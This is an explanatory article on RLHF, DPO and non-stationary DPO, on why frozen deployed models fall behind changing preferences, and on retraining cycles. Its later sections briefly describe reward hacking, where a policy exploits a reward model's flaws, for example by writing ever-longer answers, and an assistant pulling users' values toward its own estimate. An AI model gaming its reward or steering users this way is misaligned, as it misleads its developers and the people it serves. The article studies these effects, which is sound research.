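# Static deployed policies after preference-based fine-tuning, and how to keep them updated

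## What does preference-based fine-tuning fix, and when?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It produces an answer by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, relying largely on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. They then save the model, test it and release it. The released version normally stays unchanged while it is in service.

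A model released after preference-based fine-tuning stays the same until its developers update it, but the people who use it change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that values and preferences change with time, culture and context. Rules and habits of use change too. How far a released model falls behind depends first on what the training fixed, and so does how its developers can update it without damaging what the training achieved.

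The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can improve through trial and reward. A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y|x). The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and they determine the policy. A *reward model* is a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is an earlier version of the model, and preference training limits how far the new version moves from it.

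### RLHF step by step

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons or ratings of its answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) presented an early version for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the form that most later recipes start from and applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor, to produce InstructGPT.

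In the first step, demonstration, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT versions. The resulting model, the supervised policy, is the starting point for the rest of the training and also serves as the reference policy.

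In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors compared answers instead of giving marks out of ten because Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

To turn comparisons into a reward, the developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

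P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x,A) − r(x,B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimizing the sum of −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) over all pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. Because only the gap enters the formula, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and DPO depends on this property.

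The Bradley-Terry model also reduces disagreement between labellers to a single number. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If 73% of labellers prefer A to B, a reward model fitted to their choices gives A a reward about 1 higher, but doesn't record who the other 27% were or why they chose B. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Those preferences matched other labellers' fairly well. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labellers had an accuracy of about 72% on that group and 70% on the rest. The reward model also depends on the instructions labellers receive. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same people judging the same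 answers would presumably have produced a somewhat different reward model under the second set of instructions.

In the third step the policy itself changes. For each of about 31,000 further prompts, the current policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges anything at this stage. The reward model stands in for the labellers, and its own weights stay fixed throughout. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise is

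average of r(x,y) over the policy's own answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. It uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers that the new policy produces, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The developers choose the number β, which sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

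Without the penalty, the policy would drift into regions where the reward model has no training examples and its scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues give a simple case in which the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text sounded. Without a penalty, they would expect the policy to write incoherent text that scored well. The penalty also preserves some variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward would put all its probability on a single top-scoring answer.

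The recipe worked well by its own measure, labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

### The optimal policy, and an example with two answers

The objective in the third step has an exact solution, which makes it possible to see what the training is aiming at without running it:

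π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) over all possible answers y, only makes the probabilities add up to one.

For a single prompt x, the objective is the average of r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's answers y. If we solve the formula above for r and substitute the result, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

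For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. With β = 1, the fine-tuned policy gives A a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 73%. With β = 0.5, the penalty is half as strong, and A's probability rises to e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%.

Although A scores higher, always answering A would give a lower total than answering it 88% of the time, because the penalty would rise by more than the reward. At β = 0.5, the 88% policy has an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for a total of about 0.72. A policy that always answered A would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65.

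The example also shows how a β below 1 amplifies a majority preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards of 1 and 0 mean that 73% of people prefer A. If the policy starts out giving both answers equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give A 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 the odds are squared, so about seven users in eight receive the answer that about three people in four prefer. With β = 0.1, more than 99.99% of users would receive A.

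The formula also multiplies by the reference policy π_ref, so an answer that π_ref almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high. Preference training therefore mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already give. Real training runs only approximate the optimum, but all these effects still occur in the same direction.

### From the optimum to DPO

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a great deal of sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

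r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute from the two policies. The second is not, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and there are far too many to list. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels. This term is the free shift from earlier. The comparisons contain no information about it, so no information is lost when it cancels.

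What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through policies alone. Writing π_θ for the policy in training, and asking for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The developers average this loss over all the pairs in the dataset and minimise it like any other classification loss. The quantity β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

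The two-answer example can serve as a check. A and B start at 50% each, and the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives A 88% and B 12%. The implicit rewards are about 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. These levels are wrong, since the original scores were 1 and 0, but the gap between them is still exactly 1, and comparisons can measure only that gap.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

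In theory, then, RLHF and DPO aim at the same policy, but they differ somewhat in practice. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that DPO only widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers. It often does so by making both less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected answer. The lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning has performed slightly better in several controlled comparisons, but adds that the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. The similarity between the methods matters more for what a released model holds fixed, because standard DPO, like the basic form of RLHF, fits a policy to an existing set of preference comparisons.

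### Three dates in one model

Suppose that after release people change their minds about A and B, and 73% of them now prefer B, which corresponds to rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B. The frozen policy still chooses A 88% of the time, whereas a policy trained on the new preferences would choose it 12% of the time.

The frozen policy earns an average reward of 0.12 under the new standard, while the reference policy, with its even split, would earn 0.5. Preference training used to help on this prompt, but now it does worse than no preference training. The milder policy from β = 1 would earn 0.27, so the harder the developers pushed towards the old preference, the less reward the policy earns after the reversal.

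Three things become fixed while a preference-tuned model is being made, usually at different times, so you can't judge the model's age by its release date alone.

The comparisons were collected first. They record how particular people, following a particular set of instructions, judged an earlier model's answers to the prompts users were sending at the time. They also reflect the labellers' shortcuts. For example, the summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source text. One explanation the team offers is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

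The reward model is fixed when the developers finish fitting it. It uses the labellers' comparisons to score answers that no labeller saw, but it adds no information about what people want after those comparisons were made. The policy's weights are fixed last, when the developers save the checkpoint (a stored copy of the weights) they later release. A model released in November may therefore have been trained with a reward model from August, which was fitted to judgements from April.

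A policy with newer weights therefore doesn't necessarily reflect newer preferences. A developer who reruns the third step of RLHF against last year's reward model gets a new policy trained on last year's preferences. To update those preferences, someone has to collect new comparisons and refit the reward model before retraining the policy. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these second and third steps "can be iterated continuously".

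DPO has no separate date at which the reward is fixed. Its implicit reward is a ratio between two policies, so it changes with every training step until the weights are fixed. The comparisons are still older than both the reward and the weights. Developers also have no separate reward model to refit and reuse.

The reference policy can also carry old preferences forward. Suppose developers take the earlier model, which gives A 88%, and retrain it on the reversed rewards at β = 0.5. If they use the original policy as the reference, which splits evenly between A and B, the retrained model gives B 88%. If they use the released model itself, with the same comparisons and β, the penalty keeps the new policy close to the old preferences, and the result is an even split.

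Current models have more than three dates. Lambert describes leading systems as the product of many rounds of post-training, with RLHF as one of several components. Tülu 3, a model with a fully public recipe, was trained on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. These kinds of data probably go out of date at different speeds, since a shift in public opinion might change the tone people prefer but not the correct answer to a sum.

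AI judges make it even harder to date the preferences in a dataset. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain judgments from a strong language model instead of a person. The model's preferences were fixed earlier, during its own training, so a dataset built this year can reflect preferences much older than its creation date suggests.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

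*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers train the model and stop changing its weights. They and outside testers then examine that exact version, which is the one users receive. When the developers later want to improve it, they gather feedback, train a successor and repeat the sequence, while the deployed model stays unchanged.

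Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this separation in its documentation for programmers. In recent generations, each model ID refers to a single snapshot whose weights and configuration the company does not change, and an updated version gets a new ID. Some older models also have short aliases that point to the newest dated snapshot, so a program that uses an alias can move to different weights without its code changing. Users of chat products often have less information. The Oxford group says there is little transparency about how often the models behind these products change.

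The advantage of freezing a policy is that test results describe the system people use. Critics object to the assumption that learning can be over. *Position* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this practice the "train-then-fix paradigm". It argues that a system that cannot be optimal, but still receives a signal about how well it is doing, faces a continual learning problem whether or not its developers treat it as one. On this view, freezing the policy only delays the problem. The argument is strongest where a reliable signal exists after release, and whether chatbot users provide one is disputed.

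A model with frozen weights can still behave differently when its prompt changes, because the policy maps each prompt to a distribution over answers. An operator who adds the line "our readers now prefer B" to every prompt may well get B most of the time from a model that otherwise gives A 88% of the time. The added line doesn't change the weights, which already determined the distribution for the longer prompt. Memory features work similarly. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, the surrounding software has looked it up and added it to the prompt.

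Sampling is another source of variation. The software divides the network's raw score for each token by a number called the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). At a temperature near zero, it always picks the most likely token, and at a very high one, its choice approaches a random draw from the whole vocabulary. If A and B are single tokens and the policy gives A 88% at temperature 1, A gets 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2.

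However, no temperature setting brings the probability of A below half, because temperature can strengthen or weaken a preference but not reverse it. Changing the prompt can reverse it if the model still follows the new prompt after training.

### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" both for a way of collecting training data and for learning after release, which regularly causes confusion.

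Chi and colleagues define offline RLHF as training on a preference dataset collected beforehand, and online RLHF as training that gathers further preferences along the way, on answers from the current policy. Answers from the model version being trained are *on-policy* data, and answers from an earlier version or a different model are *off-policy*. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from the supervised policies, and only some used answers from the later PPO policies, so the data was largely off-policy for the final model.

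As training proceeds, the policy's answers look less and less like the examples used to train the reward model, so the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues addressed this by sending new answers to labellers throughout training and refitting the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with this online procedure to one trained offline 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, they preferred the two about equally.

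Later evidence is also mixed. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team found it important for some of the compared answers to come from the model being trained. Two later projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, instead took all their preferred answers from one large outside model and all their rejected answers from a small one, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than which model wrote them.

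None of this involves the public. The labellers in the Ziegler experiments worked through a data-labelling company, and the labelling and training happened before anyone could have used the model. A policy trained with online RLHF is fixed once it is released, like any other.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses "online learning" in the second sense, for a model that keeps improving from its interactions after release. A clearer name is *deployment-time learning*, meaning lasting changes to a system that come from its use after release. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) counts changes either to the model's parameters or to the persistent state of the software around it. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) draws a similar boundary, based on whether the system writes something back that influences its later behaviour.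 A chatbot that saves a note for next week has learned in this sense, even with frozen weights, but one that uses an earlier message within a conversation and then loses it has not.

The two meanings are independent. Ziegler and colleagues' online procedure gathered judgements continuously but finished before release. By contrast, *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) collects a day's interactions with a user and uses them to update the model's weights while the user is away. This is deployment-time learning, though the model does not change while the user is working with it.

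InstructGPT falls between the two. Customers' prompts to earlier versions helped train later ones. The public therefore shaped the result, but only by supplying the questions, because contractors decided which answers were good.

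## What goes out of date in a fixed policy?

After a release, four things can change while the weights stay the same: facts about the world, people's preferences and social norms, the mix of users and tasks, and the rules the developer wants the model to follow. A rough way to tell missing facts from the other problems is to ask whether adding the latest relevant documents to the prompt would fix the answer. If it would, the model lacked information, which a search tool can supply. If the answer would still have the wrong tone, level of caution or emphasis, the problem is in behaviour the model learned in training.

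### Four kinds of ageing

Facts about software can go out of date quickly. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared snapshots of the code repository of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and found that the number of documents fell from 11,037 in October 2024 to 3,628 in October 2025. A model trained on the older documentation may well recommend functions that have since moved or disappeared, but searching the current version would usually correct the error.

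A model sometimes favours an older fact even though the newer one is already in its weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four small open-weight models and examined cases in which a model could produce the newer fact when the prompt contained a cue about time. By the paper's measure, the models still favoured the older fact in 4% to 10% of these cases. The cue moved probability towards the newer fact in all four models, so a better prompt can help in such cases even without a search.

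Preferences are harder to look up than facts. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models from 2023 into 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. A search tool might retrieve evidence that users have become more demanding, but that wouldn't make the model's answers better.

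The mix of users and tasks can change even if nobody's preferences do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of Arena traffic in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also took up a growing share. A policy tuned mostly on English comparisons has been trained on little direct evidence of what Korean speakers like. Search can retrieve Korean documents, but it can't supply the missing comparisons. This kind of ageing is gradual, since one month's prompts were often a good guide to the next month's.

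Developers also change their own rules after a failure, a new law or a change of mind. The InstructGPT team changed its labellers' priorities within a single project, giving them different ones for the final evaluations. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a document of principles for its Claude models. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it weighs rules, which are predictable, against judgement, which copes better with unforeseen situations. Neither a new document nor a new law changes the weights of models already in service. A search tool may find the text of the law, but the policy still has to stop giving the advice that the law forbids.

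### What researchers have measured

Chatbot Arena provides the largest test of preference drift. Many of its models never changed, and voters learn the models' names only after voting. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of dated snapshots and open-weight models. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the same period, the models on offer improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across the whole site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

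The ranking of models held up much better. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9 points in 2023, but the site had few voters and few models then.

This difference matters for preference training because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores. If standards rise and every answer loses the same amount, the comparisons don't change. Judging by the Arena votes, training on comparisons from 2023 may still produce roughly the right ranking for 2024. Labels that record whether an answer is acceptable, such as a thumbs up, become outdated more easily. Chen and colleagues found that voters had become more likely to reject an answer of the same quality, so pooling such labels across years mixes different standards.

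Chen and colleagues used a fairly simple correction. For each model, they estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers who keep a few frozen models in their evaluations could do the same.

Which model wins is a coarse measure, though. Voters could come to prefer shorter or more cautious answers without changing which of two models wins more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives some reason to think that preference comparisons also go out of date. It describes chat models in production whose developers repeatedly collected new preference data and retrained their reward models. A reward model trained on data up to 18 November 2024 predicted 61.9% of the choices in the next batch of static chats, dated 29 December, and 54.6% in interactive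 chats. Guessing would get 50%. A reward model trained with the new batch reached 74.2% and 66.9%.

Six weeks is a short time for tastes to change that much, and there are more ordinary explanations. Training on a batch improves results on that batch even if nobody's preferences have changed. Reward models also become less accurate as the policy changes. The figures are good evidence for collecting fresh data, but weak evidence that changing preferences explain the whole gap.

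*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items on different dates in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. After 25 days, scores for a quarter of the presidential actions had moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points for most chatbots, and by more than 1.15 for Mistral's. Mistral's average drift kept growing, mostly because of one mid-month change to its system. Switching to another chatbot changed a judgement more than waiting a month did. The chatbots could search the web and their developers could update them at any time, so the results describe products rather than fixed policies.

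### Non-stationary DPO

Standard DPO gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If people have changed their minds in between, the two conflict, and the training treats the conflict as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) to deal with this. They start from a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on time:

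P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ( r(x,A,t) − r(x,B,t) )

Learning a separate reward for every past moment would take far too much data. NS-DPO estimates only the reward at the present time, T, and treats older comparisons as weaker evidence about it. Otherwise the derivation follows ordinary DPO, and the loss becomes

L = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) · log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

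Here the sum runs over all comparisons, t is the period in which someone made the comparison, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest period count in full, and each period further back multiplies the weight by γ. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

At γ = 0.95, a comparison 10 periods older than the newest data gets about 60% of the weight of a new one. At 20 periods the weight is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and at 50 periods it is about 8%. The length of a period matters as much as the discount. The weight falls to 36% in under five months with weekly periods and in 20 months with monthly ones.

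In the earlier example with answers A and B, suppose the dataset covers 100 periods with equal numbers of comparisons. In the first 80 periods 73% of people prefer A, and in the last 20 periods 73% prefer B. Over the whole dataset, people prefer B in only 36% of comparisons, so ordinary DPO, which has no discount, learns the old preference. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β = 0.5, the trained policy would give B 24% of the time.

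With γ = 0.95, the last 20 periods carry 65% of the total weight instead of 20%. B now wins 57% of the weighted comparisons, and the policy gives B 63% of the time, compared with 88% for a policy trained only on the new preferences. The discount moves the policy in the right direction but leaves much of the old preference in place. A smaller γ would remove more of it but would also leave less data to rely on. Even at 0.95, the 100 periods together count for only about 20 periods at full weight.

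Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the method's regret, meaning how much average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, whose scores are linear in d features. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the bound is

d · √B · n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons and B limits how far the true preferences move in total. The theorem sets γ = 1 − √( B / (dT) ), so faster drift calls for heavier discounting. Standard methods that assume fixed preferences have bounds that shrink with n^(−1/2). To halve the bound, they need four times as much data, while NS-DPO needs sixteen times as much. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows B and has comparisons from every period. In practice a developer would have to guess at B.

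### Experiments with simulated drift

All the experiments in *Right Now, Wrong Then* use simulated drift. The main score is reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly according to the final preferences. In a small artificial problem, NS-DPO stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. The other experiments fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on data spread over 100 periods:

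- To imitate a gradual change in public opinion, the team started with American survey answers and shifted them towards German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO scored above 60%, and methods that ignore time about 55%. Writing the period into the prompt made little difference.
- To imitate a sudden change, the team took the labels from one reward model up to period 51, 66 or 81, and from a different one after that. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when the change came late and most labels differed. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, it only matched DPO.
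- In a third dataset the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. With a gradual move, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.

NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift, which suggests that the discount does little harm when it isn't needed.

These results show that the method works if preferences change as they do in the simulations. But a difference between Americans and Germans is not a change over time, and swapping one reward model for another flips far more labels than any study has found people to flip. In the sudden-change version of the third dataset, the team also calculated γ from the date of the change (0.91 for a change at period 51 and 0.76 for one at period 81), which someone working with real data wouldn't know.

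Other work on changing preferences also relies on simulation. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates users whose preferences evolve over a six-month calendar, and tests whether a model keeps track of the changes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite shifting societal values as a motivation for *LifeAlign*, but they train on six existing datasets one after another. Moving from a dataset about helpfulness to one about harmlessness changes the task, and provides little evidence of how the same public's views change over the years.

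### The argument from evolving norms

Tomašev and colleagues worry more about how outdated models might affect the people who rely on them than about outdated answers. They simulate 1,000 users who gradually adapt to changing social conditions. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's values. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate and the user's current values, and pulls the user back towards that estimate with strength α.

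For a single user under steady change, the model has an exact solution. The user lags behind social conditions by (α + λ) / (λw) steps' worth of change, where w is how fast the user adapts. At the default values, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. The lag grows if the assistant learns more slowly. If its estimate is frozen (λ = 0), the user keeps falling further behind as long as conditions keep changing. The team calls this value lock-in and suggests that assistants should learn faster and pull less when their users are struggling to adapt.

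The argument depends on assistants influencing their users' values in this way, a problem that arises again with training on user approval. The proposed remedy also needs a measure of how far a user has fallen behind society, and a developer would have only rough proxies for that. The team acknowledges another weakness, which is that the model assumes society is changing in the right direction. It can't distinguish useful adaptation from, say, the erosion of human rights, where an anchor to older values might protect people.

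Tomašev and colleagues also dispute that preferences are the right thing to track. Following the philosophical work of Zhi-Xuan and others, they describe preferences as proxies for values, norms and reasons. On this view, a labeller who picks one medical answer over another is judging which better meets the standard for medical answers, rather than reporting what end users want.

If that is right, a preference can go out of date while the value behind it stays the same. Someone who wants honest advice about a drug may prefer a different answer once new evidence appears. New comparisons would record that change but not the reason for it, so they give little guidance on which other answers should change. The Arena votes fit this reading reasonably well, since voters may have seen better answers elsewhere without coming to value anything new. In practice, though, reasons are harder to collect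 in large numbers than choices.

### Is the drift real?

Some apparent drift is only inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks and saw six of the choices twice in every session. Depending on the choice, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time.

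Fixed preferences with some randomness would produce that result. A person whose chance of picking patient A stays at 90% will depart from their usual answer 10% of the time. The participants were also less consistent on difficult choices, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict for options with similar scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same problem when ten people repeated their judgements of chatbot answers after three days. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of their tests.

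Noise should not grow with time, but in the kidney study the disagreement grew slightly. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). In three of four tests on the 153 least stable participants, a model made more errors as the number of questions since its training data increased. Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could mean that they had made up their minds or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which from the choices alone. Discounting old comparisons makes sense if people have changed their minds, but it throws away good data if they are only inconsistent.

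Inconsistency can't explain the Arena trend, because it went the same way in all fourteen long-running pairs. A change of voters can't explain all of it either. Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly faster than overall. Voters who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. Harder questions might account for part of the rise, but "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts.

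The remaining possibility is that AI models themselves caused the change. This seems likely in one sense, since people who get used to better answers will probably expect more. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter harsher in the next vote, so any effect must build up slowly. The Arena data can't confirm a slow effect, because model quality rose almost in a straight line over the period and can't be separated from everything else that was growing. Chen and colleagues propose testing this by giving people stronger or weaker AI to use and then asking them to rate the same saved pairs of answers.

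## How are policies retrained on fresh preferences?

Developers usually update an outdated policy by repeating the training that produced it. They sample answers from the current model, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model, train a new policy against it, and test that policy before releasing it.

Meta's social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went through this cycle many times. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. In each cycle, the team filtered recent conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and sent a sample to trained annotators, who ranked alternative answers. The team dropped pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on these features. It used signals from live users only in a supporting role. It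 checked candidates with a second type of reward model as well as the type used in training, since a policy that exploits flaws in one may not score well on the other. It then ran seven-day trials on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight new models increased engagement, the developers' own measure of improvement.

Retraining addresses two problems. The first is that people's preferences may have changed since the last comparisons were collected. The second is that the policy's answers have changed, so the old reward model may misjudge them even if people's preferences have not. Nearly all the research on retraining concerns the second problem.

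### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

Suppose people like longer answers up to about 300 words and find anything longer tedious. If the first policy writes 50 to 150 words, the comparisons show only that longer is better, and a reward model that fits a rising straight line to them is nearly right in that range. A policy trained on that reward writes 200 words, then 400, then 600. Its score keeps rising, but past 300 words people like the answers less and less. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

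*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A reward model is a simplification that can't match human judgement everywhere, so the best fit depends on which answers it has to score. With unlimited comparisons of the old policy's answers, the reward model approaches the best fit for those answers, which is generally not the best fit for the new policy's answers. In the example, a million comparisons of short answers would still give a rising line.

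The obvious solution is to collect new comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones, giving each a weight of

w = [ π_new(y_w|x) · π_new(y_l|x) ] / [ π_old(y_w|x) · π_old(y_l|x) ]

If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to write the winning answer and twice as likely to write the losing one, the comparison counts 20 times as much. The few long answers in the old data therefore gain influence as the policy starts writing long answers. However, the fit may then depend on a handful of comparisons.

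The derivation assumes that the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is the same for the old and new data, so this probability cancels out of the formula. Reweighting can therefore help when the policy has changed, but not when people's preferences have changed.

In tests on summarising Reddit posts, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary PPO. The tests used a larger reward model in place of human judges. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reweighting. To keep the results stable, the team raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which reduces even a weight of a million to less than 1.02. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method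 reached 71.7%.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the current policy's answers without new labels. It reports faster improvement on a test of whether the model correctly complied with or refused requests.

### From video games to weekly retraining

Developers were already refreshing reward models before they applied RLHF to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. While the agent trained on rewards from the current reward model, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far.

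When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early comparisons had captured only part of what winning involves. The team concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

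Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to Anthropic's language models, updating them about once a week. They trained the best policy they could, paid crowdworkers to talk to it and choose between its answers, added those choices to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. They called this "iterated online" RLHF, although each round trained a new model instead of continuing to train the last one. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data diverse.

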